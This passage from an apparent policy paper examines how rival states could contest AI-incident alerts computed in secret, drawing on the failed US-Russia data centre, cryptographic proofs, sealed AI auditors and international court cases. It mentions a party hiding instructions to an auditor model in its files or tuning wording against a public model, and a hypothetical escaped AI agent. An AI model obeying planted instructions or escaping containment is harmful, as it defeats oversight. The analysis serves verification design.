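On 4 June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Its aim, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), was to minimise the consequences of false missile warnings and prevent a launch in response to one. Crews from both countries would work there together under two heads, one from each side, who would be "jointly responsible" for its tasks. Each country would share processed information about launches without identifying the sensors it came from.

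A joint commission would oversee the centre and decide by agreement. If it could not settle an issue within 30 days, the issue would go to the two governments. The commission could publish nothing about its work without both sides' consent. The memorandum provides for no court, arbitrator or other independent party to question the two named people at the centre.

Article 9 of the memorandum postponed the question of taxes and customs duties. Article 15 directed the commission to work out agreements on liability for damage from activities under the memorandum, and barred construction until those agreements were in force. The governments intended the centre to begin operating a year after signing.

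Instead, Russia and the United States could not agree on taxes or liability. In 2001 Bleek reported in *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* that Russia wanted American contractors to pay import duties and taxes on their work at the site, a former kindergarten, and would not exempt them from liability. That year Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, described the liability demand as covering liability "for the construction", according to Fox News. American officials worried about setting a precedent for other projects. In the early 1990s Russia had accepted sole and unconditional liability for damage from a large US programme to secure Russian weapons. Brubaker and Spector describe how Russia later resisted such terms while Washington kept demanding them.

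A leaked, unclassified U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), gives the fullest account of the liability dispute. The head of the Russian delegation asked what damage the Americans had in mind. His counterpart suggested a drunken visitor destroying computer equipment, an accident in the car park, or a design defect that made a terrorist attack more harmful to the surrounding area. The Americans did not expect catastrophic damage during construction or afterwards.

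The Russian delegation provisionally accepted that neither government would sue the other over the construction or the centre's later activity, but it still wanted contractors to carry insurance and be subject to Russian law. The quarrel that delayed the centre was therefore about builders and everyday accidents. The cable records no discussion of who would pay for a false warning, though the proposed waiver was probably broad enough to rule out such a claim.

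A 2006 settlement of similar liability questions, for a programme to dispose of plutonium, had raised hopes for the centre, but by 2007 there was a bigger obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reported that year that Russian officials were linking the centre's future to American plans for ten missile interceptors in Poland. They did not want to reveal sensitive details of their warning system to a country that was deploying those weapons. Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, reported that the centre had still not been set up 12 years after the first agreement.

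Secure computation would avoid some of these problems, because each state could use its own computers without foreign builders. But Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2001 that Russian officers would not rely on American information when relations were tense. B might still distrust a joint alert for the same reason, knowing that half of the sum came from A.

### Protecting those who warn

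Lawmakers sometimes shield people who give warnings because they might otherwise keep quiet. The US government tracks satellites and debris and shares the results with companies and other countries. A federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 2274, makes the government and those acting for it immune from lawsuits over this service. A satellite operator therefore cannot sue if a false warning leads it to waste fuel, or if it gets no warning and loses the satellite. But a national statute cannot release a state from a duty it owes another state under a treaty.

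International organisations often have wider protection. A 1946 convention gives the United Nations immunity from legal process unless the UN waives it, and requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private claims. Haitian cholera victims argued that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to provide them with a way to settle their claims, but a US appeals court rejected the argument in 2016. If an international organisation ran the machine under similar terms, a hospital harmed by a false alert could have nowhere to take its claim.

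Brubaker and Spector give an example that shows why a helpful state would want immunity. If the United States did nothing about the safety of Russian reactors, an accident might cost it $50 million in contamination at home. If its help made it liable for all the damage from an accident, it could owe many billions. Likewise, A can avoid liability for false alerts by staying out of the system. Immunity would remove that reason to stay out, but it would also protect an official who entered 80 on purpose.

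### How each rule would change behaviour

A and B have at least four options. Each state could bear its own losses and give up claims against the other, while citizens and companies could still sue. Full immunity would block those suits too. A shared fund could pay for losses from any alert, right or wrong. Under strict liability, a state would pay for a false entry even if nobody was careless.

| Rule | Effect on reporting | Effect on silence | Effect on B's reaction to an alert | What a forum must establish |
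|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state bears its own loss | A need not fear B's claims, but gains nothing by checking its score | A pays nothing for B's losses if it hides an incident | B pays for its own precautions, so it has reason to be careful | Nothing between A and B |
| Shared fund | A pays part of the bill even when its report is true | Silence avoids that bill, unless the fund also covers missed alerts | B may overreact because A pays part of the cost | B's loss, and that the alert led to it |
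| Strict liability for a false entry | A has reason to check its score carefully | A may enter too little if only high scores lead to claims | B may overreact if it expects A to pay | A's true score and B's loss |
| Full immunity | Officials, operators and programmers can report without fear of lawsuits | Hiding an incident carries no legal cost | B pays for its own precautions | Nothing |

A fund would be the easiest way to compensate B without opening any records, but it could encourage overreaction. Suppose a shutdown would cost B $10 million and prevent damage that B expects to average $6 million. If B paid the full cost, it would leave the network running. If A and B financed the fund equally and it repaid the full cost, B would bear only $5 million and would shut the network down. If the fund repaid half, B would bear $7.5 million ($5 million directly and $2.5 million through the fund)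 and would leave the network running.

Strict liability would make A take more care, and a forum would not have to decide whether the clerk had lied or made a mistake. If it covered incidents that companies had concealed, A would also have a reason to question companies more closely. But the forum would still need to know the true score. Even if inspectors always recognised a false score, three random checks a year would give them a 25% chance of seeing it, so a $10 million penalty would cost A only $2.5 million on average. The penalty would have to be $40 million to make the average cost equal B's loss, and few governments would be likely to agree to that.

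Liability would also have to cover both numbers that are too high and numbers that are too low. If A paid for entering 80 instead of 30 but not for entering 30 instead of 85, its officials would be safer choosing the lower number whenever they were unsure. Damages for a missed alert are harder to calculate, however, because B would have to show what it would have done with a warning. The states would also need a margin for honest disagreement, since two careful officials could give the same incident 75 and 80.

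The American and Russian lawyers' provisional waiver suggests that rivals may find it easier to waive claims against each other than to agree on what to pay for errors. A and B could waive claims and still require each other to explain a disputed entry. The Moscow centre's commission could have discussed a false warning even with the waiver in force, but either side could have blocked a decision. A commission for joint alerts would need the power to continue an inquiry and publish a finding even if one of the two governments objected.

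## Contesting an alert with proofs instead of data

Before reaching a finding, such a commission would have to know what the complaining state thinks went wrong. There are four possible complaints, and each calls for different evidence.

| Complaint | Example | How to test it | What the test reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule was wrong | A enters 100, B enters 10, and no alert goes out | Run the program on invented scores and discuss the results | Nothing about the real scores, unless the invented ones resemble them |
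| The computation was wrong | A enters 30, B enters 45, and an alert goes out | Find the first step at which two records of the computation differ, and check it | The numbers in that step, unless they are encrypted |
| My entry was misread | B seals a score of 45, but the machine uses 54 | B proves that the two numbers differ | Only the mismatch, if B uses a zero-knowledge proof |
| Your entry was false | A enters 80 when its true score is 30 | Compare the entry with a signed record, or let a sealed AI model read A's files | Whether they match, or the model's answers |

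If B receives an alert that it doesn't believe, it will rarely know which complaint applies, because it knows only its own score. Checking the rule and the computation first makes sense because the states can do that without opening anyone's incident records. If both are sound, the fault must be in an entry.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a similar difficulty in checking how rival states use AI chips. When a technical check fails, the parties can't tell whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or faulty software. States could cheat with little risk if they could dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every bug as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure in which they disclose more at each stage until they can attribute the problem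 to error or malice.

### Running the computation again

If an alert is checked by repeating the calculation, and B may change its entry each time, B can use its appeals to find out A's score. Suppose A entered 80 and B entered 45, so an alert went out and B knows that A entered at least 75. B then claims that its clerk made a mistake and keeps asking for new runs.

| B enters | Result | What B knows about A's entry |
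|---|---|---|
| 45 (the original run) | Alert | 75 to 100 |
| 32 | No alert | 75 to 87 |
| 39 | No alert | 75 to 80 |
| 42 | Alert | 78 to 80 |
| 41 | Alert | 79 or 80 |
| 40 | Alert | 80 |

Five appeals are enough here because the original alert had already ruled out every score below 75. Without that information, B might need seven runs to tell apart 82 possibilities: the 81 scores from 20 to 100, and "below 20", which B cannot narrow further. Six yes-or-no answers can separate only 2⁶ = 64 possibilities, but seven can separate 2⁷ = 128.

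A right of appeal therefore needs either fixed entries or a strict limit on runs. If both states must prove that they are reusing their sealed scores, a correct repeat gives the same answer and B learns nothing new. If the answer changes, at least one of the runs was faulty. A repeat would therefore expose a temporary hardware fault, but not a programming mistake that gives the same wrong answer every time.

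Fixed entries protect A only while the rule stays the same. Suppose A entered 70 and B entered 45, and no alert went out because the total of 115 was below the threshold of 120. If the commission then lowered the threshold to 110 and applied it to the old scores, an alert would go out, and B could work out that A had entered between 65 and 74. Applying a new threshold only to future scores would be safer.

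A limit on the number of runs would have to be very low, because the original alert in the table leaves B with only 26 possible scores, and two more runs with entries it chooses would cut these to six or seven.

Even an honest correction reveals information about A's score. If the machine used 54 although B had sealed 45, B can prove the mismatch and the commission can order a new run with the sealed score. If B's clerk sealed 54 by mistake, all the seals match, and B needs permission to change its entry. If A entered 70, the first run gives an alert and the corrected run does not, so B learns that A entered a score between 66 and 74. A might well suspect that the mistake was deliberate. To guard against deliberate mistakes, the commission could allow a correction only if, before the alert, B had also sealed the report from which the clerk copied the score.

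### Proving something about one's own entry

A state that wants to clear itself could use a zero-knowledge proof about its sealed score. Suppose state A entered 30 and state B entered 95, and other countries blame A for the alert. A proves that its entry was below 50 without revealing the number. Anyone who accepts the proof can then work out that B entered at least 71, because A entered at most 49 and the total was at least 120.

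A has cleared itself by exposing B and, in effect, accusing it. The more A proves about its own entry, the more it reveals about B's. If A proves that its entry was below some number t, B's entry must have been at least 121 − t. For example, a proof that A entered less than 31 would show that B entered at least 90.

B never agreed to release that information, and its high score may have been true. The treaty could require B's consent to such proofs, but B could then stop an innocent rival from clearing itself. Showing the proofs only to the commission might be better.

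These proofs would be most useful when the machine malfunctions. Suppose A and B enter their true scores of 30 and 45, and a malfunction produces an alert. A infers that B entered at least 90, and B infers that A entered at least 75, so each has reason to fear that the other had a serious incident. If each proves to the commission that its entry was below 50, the total cannot have been more than 98. The commission then knows, without seeing either score, that the alert was wrong and that the error was in the computation.

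The states should hand over their proofs at the same time. If A went first, B would learn that A's score was below 50 and could then decline to prove anything itself.

They would also have to prepare for this before the first alert, because if B had never sealed its entry, it would have nothing to base a later proof on. In *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing*, Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen (2023) compared 37 schemes that combine private computation with ways to check the result. They note that methods for private computation often do not, by themselves, let anyone verify the computation.

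Even with a seal, A's proof would give no evidence of A's true score unless A also tied the entry to a signed record of the incident.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A referee could settle a disputed computation by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search until it finds the first step where two servers' records differ. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) proposed this approach, known as refereed delegation, for customers who hire servers they don't trust. The later paper *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) shows that the customer can determine the correct answer as long as one server is honest. This suits two rival states, which cannot count on an honest majority.

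Each server's record covers the full state of its computer, including memory, after every step. The referee needs about 30 rounds for a computation of a billion steps, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

The referee can also ask for more than one intermediate state at a time. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2019) point out in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that this reduces the number of rounds but increases the data the servers must send. If each round divided the disputed stretch into a thousand parts, three rounds would be enough for a billion steps.

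A calculation with two scores and one threshold hardly needs such a procedure. It would matter more if the states used an AI model to grade their incident reports, because running a large model takes an enormous number of operations. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. It mainly addresses disputes about how a company trained a model, but the method also works for a finished model's answers.

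When two computers disagree about the result of a training run, each sends the referee short digital fingerprints of the model taken at intervals during training. The fingerprints show roughly where the two versions began to differ. The computers repeat that stretch, taking fingerprints more often, until they narrow the disagreement to a single training step. They then compare fingerprints for each operation in that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee repeats only the first operation on which they disagree, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. With 20 fingerprints at each level, each computer repeats less than 6% of the training.

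Results can also differ when nobody is cheating. Computers round numbers at each step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Without a remedy, an honest state could appear to be cheating merely because it used a different type of chip. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes chips add numbers in the same order. It makes some tasks much slower, and on one chip it roughly doubled the time that a model with eight billion parameters took to answer.

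Their protocol doesn't need to keep secrets from the referee, which has the model and the training data and may receive all the numbers that go into the disputed operation. In a joint alert, the disputed step might be checking whether 125 is at least 120. Anyone who saw that step would learn the total, and B could subtract its own 45 to get A's score of 80. If the disputed operation were part of a model reading A's incident report, the operation's inputs might contain much of the report in numerical form.

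The servers could avoid this by working on encrypted data throughout, or the server that claimed to be right could give the referee a zero-knowledge proof of only the disputed step. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a whole program takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running it, and that a proof for one pass through a fairly small neural network takes more than a minute. Proving a single operation should take much less.

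Refereed delegation can show that a server didn't follow the program, but not that the program was wrong. If the program tested for "more than 120" by mistake, two honest servers would agree on the wrong answer, and the referee would have no disagreement to resolve.

### Testing the rule on invented scores

The states can find that mistake without secret data by running the program on every possible pair of scores. With whole-number scores from 0 to 100, there are only 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs. The faulty program gives the wrong answer for the 81 pairs that add up to exactly 120. If testers tried only 100 pairs at random, they would have about a 45% chance of missing the mistake.

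*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot in which two organisations used invented data to agree on a program. The nonprofit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test an AI model on a set of biology questions. In a real case each side would have wanted to hide its contribution, so each also supplied a made-up version in the same format. A researcher could write and test the program on the made-up versions. Both sides inspected and approved the code before it ran on the protected versions inside trusted hardware.

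The whole process took 28 minutes, including just over one minute for the transfer and computation. It was an easy case because the parties were friendly, were all on the same call, and used an old public model and five rows of questions as stand-ins for secrets. Rival governments would probably need much longer to approve a program, but the method would be the same.

The states can also use invented scores to debate whether the rule is wise. B could ask whether 100 and 10 should produce no alert. But if B asked just after a quiet month, A might guess that B had entered about 10. The states could avoid such hints by discussing a standard list of examples at fixed times.

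If an AI model did the grading, the states could not test it on every possible incident report. They would have to choose examples, and a state that knew the examples could prepare for them. Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification* that a party that knows the details of a test can pass it while defying its purpose. The states might therefore keep some invented reports secret from each other, but each would then have to trust that the other's were fair.

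### A sealed AI model as judge

Resolving the complaint "your entry was false" often takes judgement. Two officials can agree on every fact about an escaped agent and still disagree about whether to score it 30 or 80. A human custodian could read A's files and form an opinion. Several recent proposals would give that job to an AI model inside trusted hardware, which would read the files, answer a question about them and retain nothing. Harack sees this lack of retention as an advantage of software over human inspectors, who can remember and repeat what they see.

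Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a capable model could act as the trusted third party in tasks too loosely defined for cryptography. The parties would first agree on the model, the exact question and the permitted answers. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customer data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only yes or no. The researchers acknowledge that trust in such an answer rests on assumptions about the model and its surroundings, whereas a cryptographic protocol comes with a mathematical proof.

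Each state could also send its own model. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who must describe an idea to an investor to sell it, but fears the investor will steal it. Both send AI agents into trusted hardware. The inventor's agent can reveal everything, because the hardware deletes the session unless the agents agree on a sale. Similarly, A's agent could show B's agent the whole incident record, and only a finding they agreed on would leave the hardware.

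Stephenson and colleagues expect the agents to make mistakes, so they limit what the buyer's agent may spend and let the seller's agent refuse an offer. The two states could similarly limit how much a finding can change a score and let either agent decline to make a finding.

A's agent would also have to recognise that it was safe to speak. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten models playing the inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.45 when told they were inside trusted hardware. When a simulated attestation check then failed, all ten revealed less, and the average fell to 0.09. When the check succeeded, the average rose only to 0.47. Seven models revealed more, but three revealed less, including one whose score fell by 0.53. If A's agent held back records in the same way, B's agent might conclude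 that A had something to hide.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) is the fullest test so far. One party sends questions to an AI auditor running in trusted hardware. The auditor searches the other party's files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at about 80 bits, too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. But a score from 0 to 100 contains less than seven bits, and B could find it with seven true-or-false questions, so the states would have to agree on the questions as well as their number. Rowstron mentions that the party under audit could approve each question before the auditor answers it.

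Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The first two of five questions asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. When the code was paired with the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers were yes, and Rowstron inspected the other five and found them justified. When it was paired with a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were no. Each audit took 20 to 91 minutes.

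This suggests that a sealed model could check whether an incident report broadly matches the files behind it. The experiment did not test secrecy, because Rowstron simulated the trusted hardware and sent the code to a commercial model outside it. No one tried to deceive the auditor, either. The hardware would be a serious weakness if the files contained real state secrets. Harack thinks that existing products are probably good enough for commercial AI models, but that it might be "foolhardy" to rely on them against a determined United States or China.

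### When the judge is wrong

A sealed model would replace one source of error with another. The other three questions in Rowstron's test were about the quality of the code, such as whether it seemed complete. The code was the same throughout, so the answers should not have changed when Rowstron swapped the papers that the auditor's questioner had read, but 18 of the 63 did. Rowstron considers most of those 18 borderline cases, which are also the cases that states would be most likely to dispute.

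Rowstron also gave another AI tool full access to the code and compared its answers with the auditor's. The two disagreed on 11 of 105 answers. In one case, the auditor had accepted a program as complete although, according to the second tool, its source files were empty shells. In another, the auditor had reported insecure home-made encryption that the second tool could not find. The auditor could evidently both miss real problems and report false ones, although the second tool may sometimes have been wrong too.

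A state that has lost because of such an error needs some way to appeal. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, an online post about a prototype, proposes one. The post argues that if the model flags a party by mistake, some context must exist that would show the mistake. The flagged party therefore has a period to supply that context, either by correcting a small flaw in the data that caused the error or by proposing a second question whose answer would clear the party. For example, a company might show that what looked like the name of a public figure was the internal name of a product. The model evaluates the appeal inside the hardware, so the other party never sees the evidence.

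This would work well for simple misunderstandings. But if the model wrongly concludes that A's laboratory had a serious incident, A may have no document to show that nothing happened. The outcome of each appeal also gives B another clue about A's files. And if the same model reviews the appeal, it may repeat the mistake.

A dishonest state could use appeals too. Because the prototype uses a publicly available model, which lets both parties inspect it, A could practise on its own copy until it found wording that got the result it wanted. It could also hide instructions to the model in its incident files. The post suggests choosing one of several models at random at the last moment, since wording that works on one may not work on the others. In Rowstron's system, both the auditor and the party under audit sign a record of every file the auditor reads, so anyone who later examined the files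 could prove the trick, though somebody would have to suspect it first.

With software like that of Arun and colleagues, A and B could rerun the approved model and confirm that it answered "false" when it read A's files, but they still would not know whether that answer was right. To find out, they could ask a different model or let a person read the files.

Some evidence suggests that models can settle disputes much as people do. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (2026) examines Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. When bettors dispute an outcome, holders of a digital currency called UMA vote on it. Advanced models with access to public information closely matched the final decisions. But they could not predict from the wording of the rules which bets would lead to a dispute, so a careful reading of the states' agreement is unlikely to prevent every dispute.

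In those disputes, anyone could look up the evidence and criticise the decision. With a sealed model, the losing state may have only a one-word output to criticise. Rowstron's auditor records its reasoning but encrypts it so that only the audited party can read it. A could reveal the reasoning to defend itself, but B would need A's consent to use it to challenge a finding in A's favour.

Erasing the session would make matters worse by destroying the evidence for an appeal along with the secrets. The states could keep the encrypted files and reasoning until the time for appeals had passed, but that would leave more time for someone to steal them.

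A sealed model therefore weakens the claim that no forum can see the inputs, because it can read them on the forum's behalf. But the forum would have to rely on the model's judgment without being able to question it about its reasons. The forum also could not hold the model accountable for a mistake, so it could question only the people who had chosen the model and approved its instructions.

### When there is no alert to contest

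Most of these methods begin with a complaint. Both states receive a false alert, and either can object if it thinks the alert is wrong. When an alert is missed, the states may have nothing to object to. If A hides an incident by entering 30 instead of 85, only people in A know that something is wrong, and they don't want to appeal.

Even two honest states can overlook a missed alert. Suppose A enters 85 and B enters 45, but a malfunction suppresses the alert. A concludes that B entered at most 34, and B concludes that A entered at most 74. Both conclusions are false, but neither state has reason to doubt its own. They would discover the error only by comparing scores.

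To prevent this error, the states should require a proof of correct computation with every result, including "no alert", without waiting for a complaint. If a proof was missing or failed the check, both states would know at once.

Proofs of this kind would not reveal a false entry, and a sealed model might not either. In Shumailov and colleagues' example, the regulator and the company receive a report from the model only if it finds a violation, so they would never notice one it had missed. The same paper includes a small test of whether a model could recognise correct solutions to a puzzle about colouring a network. Of the solutions the model accepted, 83% were correct, but it accepted only 14% of all the correct solutions. That model is now badly out of date, but any judge of incident reports with the same pattern of errors would be dangerous, because it would overlook most real incidents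 without anyone knowing, even though it would seldom accuse anyone wrongly.

The appeals procedure in *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* has the same gap. A party can contest a flag, but it has no way to appeal when it thinks the model should have raised one and didn't. The post argues that because appeals can correct false alarms, designers can make the model more sensitive to reduce misses. Between rival states, a more sensitive model would be risky, since every false alarm might lead to a shutdown or a diplomatic protest before the appeal was over.

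Random checks would help more, because they need no complaint. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network seal records of all the work that a data centre's AI chips do. The other side later picks some of these records at random, and the owner must submit them to a guarded facility that releases only an answer in an agreed form. A and B could do the same with incident files from quiet months, so that neither could rely on the other's ignorance to keep an incident hidden.

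The auditor-in-a-box post proposes using an independent human auditor to find what such checks leave out. The auditor would have wide access to the company and return regularly to look for things nobody had thought to ask about.

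## Secret evidence before courts and panels

An auditor can inspect only what a state agrees to show. If B disputes an alert and A refuses to open the report behind its score of 80, the commission has to decide what to conclude from the refusal. Judges have faced similar refusals over naval orders, military files, loan terms and intelligence on suspected terrorists. Their responses have depended largely on whether the party withholding the evidence had a duty to disclose it.

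### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain reported 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later the British navy returned without Albania's consent and cut loose 22 mines. The two governments then asked the International Court of Justice whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and whether Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

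Albania argued that the warships had come to intimidate it and to report on its coastal defences. A British commander's report mentioned orders known as XCU, so the judges asked to see them. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. According to the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the judges could not use the refusal to draw any conclusions "differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". They looked instead at what the ships had done. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position and had not reacted against the coast even after the explosions. By 14 votes to 2, the judges found the passage lawful, although they thought Britain had also meant it as a show of force.

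Albania's silence did more harm to its case. It denied knowing about the mines, and the judges never established who had laid them. The judges also refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. But they reasoned that a state's exclusive control of its territory often keeps the victim from obtaining direct proof, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

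Some of the evidence came from Albania's behaviour. It had fired towards British cruisers in May, and its look-outs had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the explosions it protested about the British minesweeping but not about the minefield, and opened no inquiry. The rest came from naval experts the court sent to the coast. They estimated that the minelayers had worked for at least two hours and had at times been within about 500 metres of the shore. From one of the look-out posts, the experts could see and hear a small, blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night.

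The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, and they held it responsible by 11 votes to 5. Albania had almost two hours to warn the ships after its look-outs reported them. No treaty on mines applied in peacetime, so the judges based the duty to warn on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity".

B could use the same reasoning after a missed alert. Suppose A entered 30 instead of 85, and an AI agent that had escaped from a laboratory in A later damaged B's networks. Proof that the agent came from A would not be enough. B would have a better case if it could also show that A's ministry was monitoring the laboratory, that the laboratory had cut its internet connection the day before, and that A held no inquiry afterwards. The panel could then find, without seeing A's score or records, that A knew about the incident. But if the agent never left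 the laboratory, B might have no evidence to support an inference.

One dissenting judge, Zoričić, thought the majority had read too much into Albania's conduct. He argued that the government was new and had no experience of international practice, and that nobody knew when the mines had been laid or what the weather had been. A new AI agency could also use inexperience as an excuse for reacting oddly to an incident.

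Britain said it had swept the channel to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them. The judges rejected this defence and found that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, though they relied on the recovered mines when they decided the main question. By analogy, B probably could not lawfully break into A's computers to save logs from deletion, but a panel might still use whatever B found there.

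### A single judge with no transcript

Nearly half a century later, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wanted Croatian documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. Croatia cited the British refusal and argued that only it could determine its own security needs.

The appeals judges disagreed in October 1997. They said the rule under which the International Court of Justice had asked for the naval orders was not mandatory, whereas the Security Council had obliged every state to cooperate with the tribunal. If states could withhold any document by citing national security, they could withhold those that showed whether an accused person was guilty.

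The judges did accept that some secrets were legitimate, and they suggested a way to limit disclosure. The state would show its documents to a single judge in a closed session, without the other side present and without a transcript. The state would also supply certified translations so that the tribunal's own translators need not see the documents. The judge would return any documents that were irrelevant or whose secrecy mattered more than their relevance. The state could black out parts of the rest if a senior official signed an explanation.

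For an exceptionally sensitive document of little relevance, a minister could instead sign a statement describing it and giving the reasons for withholding it. If those reasons did not satisfy the judge, the tribunal could formally find that the state had broken its duty and report it to the Security Council. The tribunal could do no more because it had no power to impose sanctions on states, as IWPR's *The Appeals Chamber 'Subpoena Decision'* (1997) pointed out. Such a report would be little threat to China or the United States, because either could veto any sanctions.

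The tribunal later covered such requests in Rule 54 *bis*. IRMCT's *Orders to States for producing documents or information* explains that judges must consider a state's security interests when they decide whether to order disclosure or attach protective measures, which was meant to encourage states to cooperate. In 2006 the appeals judges also held that a state need not hand over intelligence that it neither owned nor originated. A could exploit a similar exception if it had learned of an incident from an ally, so the treaty would have to specify whether parties must disclose information they received from others.

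*Rome Statute Art. 72*, part of the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, takes a more cooperative approach. The court and the state first consider using another source, a summary, a redacted version or a closed hearing. A state that still refuses must give specific reasons, unless giving them would itself harm its national security. That exception is understandable, but a state with something to hide could also use it.

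For a disputed score, A and B could agree on a short list of cleared readers. One of them would go to A's ministry, open the sealed score of 80 and the sealed report behind it, and check both against the published commitments. A could then not substitute a report written after the alert. The reader would tell the panel only whether the report supported the score, did not support it, or left the matter unclear.

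If the panel needed to see parts of the report too, A would have to have sealed each page separately, with its own random number. A single hash of the whole report matches only the whole report, so the panel could not use it to check a version with one page blacked out. With separate seals, A could open page three, which describes how serious the incident was, without opening page four, which describes the gap in its network.

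### Canada's aircraft loans

A panel can also draw conclusions without seeing the record. In 1999 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) considered Brazil's complaint that Canada was subsidising sales of regional jets. The original panel had asked Canada for the terms on which its export credit agency had financed one sale. Canada refused, saying that Brazil had not yet made a case that Canada had to answer and that the panel's procedures for protecting confidential business information were too weak. Canada had proposed those procedures itself, and the panel had changed only one point, at Brazil's request.

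The Appellate Body rejected both excuses. It held that members have a duty to answer such requests, because otherwise a party could prevent a panel from establishing the facts. A panel may ask before the complaining state has proved anything, and the panel judges whether there is a case to answer. If a party still refuses, the panel may infer that the missing information would have hurt that party. The Appellate Body stressed that this adverse inference is a reasonable conclusion from the facts and not a punishment.

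Even so, Brazil lost on this point. The panel had declined to draw the inference because Brazil had not shown by other means that the loan was on better terms than the market offered. The Appellate Body said it might well have decided differently, but it saw no legal error and let the panel's finding stand. The WTO's subsidies agreement has a firmer rule for one type of case, under which panels "should draw adverse inferences" when a party fails to cooperate. A and B could adopt that wording if they did not want to leave the inference to the panel's discretion.

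B would face Brazil's difficulty if its only evidence were the alert and its own score of 45, but it might also be able to point to A's behaviour. A government that really had an incident worth 80 would normally respond, for example by shutting down a system or warning its companies. If A did nothing of the kind, that would suggest that the score of 80 was false, and A's refusal to open the report would strengthen the suspicion.

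### What a refusal can prove

The case for an adverse inference against A has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A promised to show the panel the report behind its score if there was a dispute.
2. The report exists, and A still has it.
3. The panel asked for it in a way that would not harm A's security.
4. A refused without a good reason.
5. A state whose report supported its score would probably have shown it.
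6. So A's report probably does not support its score.

The first premise depends on the treaty. Without a duty to disclose, A could refuse as Britain did, and the panel would have less reason to hold the refusal against it. A published seal would support the second premise by showing that A had a particular document on a particular day. Without one, the WTO's Appellate Body had to assume that Canada held the loan terms because Canada had not denied it. A could still claim to have lost the random number needed to open the seal, so the states might agree to treat such a loss as a refusal.

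What the panel can infer from a refusal also depends on which seal A refuses to open. Opening the sealed score would show only what A entered, which B already knows from the alert should be at least 75. If A refused to open the score, the panel might suspect a fault in the computation. Only a refusal to open the report would suggest that the score was untrue.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A truthful state may have an honest reason to refuse, and if the panel penalised the refusal, it would be punishing the state for keeping the kind of secret that the machine custodian was meant to protect.

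The seriousness of this objection depends on how often truthful states refuse to open their reports. Suppose that in 100 disputes, 20 scores are false and the state refuses in 18 of those cases. The other 80 scores are true, but some of those states also refuse.

| Truthful states that refuse | All refusals | Share of refusals that hide a false score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 of 80 | 82 | 22% |
| 24 of 80 | 42 | 43% |
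| 4 of 80 | 22 | 82% |

In the first row, the panel learns almost nothing from a refusal, since 20% of the scores were false to begin with. In the last row, a refusal is strong evidence. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates, but they show that an adverse inference is fair only if truthful states can comply easily.

The states can arrange disclosure in steps, from least to most revealing. State A could begin with a zero-knowledge proof that its sealed score matches a signed record. If that did not settle the matter, a minister could sign a summary of the report. After that, a single cleared reader could see one page, then the whole report. The full panel would read it only as a last resort. If A refused one step but accepted another that answered the question, the panel would draw no inference from the refusal. It would draw one only if A refused every step, because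 few honest states would have reason to refuse them all.

This reply seems right to me in principle but has limits in practice. Some incidents may be so sensitive that even a summary would reveal the weakness, and a state that expected such incidents might not sign the treaty. Even 82% falls well short of the certainty the judges demanded in the Corfu Channel case. A refusal could justify a finding that A had failed to support its score, and perhaps a rule that B may disregard A's scores until A opens the report, but not a finding that A had lied.

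The weaker finding may be enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, since A had a duty to explain itself and did not. The second step of the sceptical argument is therefore too strong here as well. A panel can sometimes judge A because A has kept the inputs hidden.

B could abuse this procedure by disputing every alert in order to read A's reports. Canada's argument that a complainant should first make out a case is stronger between military rivals than between trading partners. But B will seldom have much evidence at the start, so a strict test would block honest complaints too. A limit of, say, two challenges a year might work better.

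### Answering evidence one cannot see

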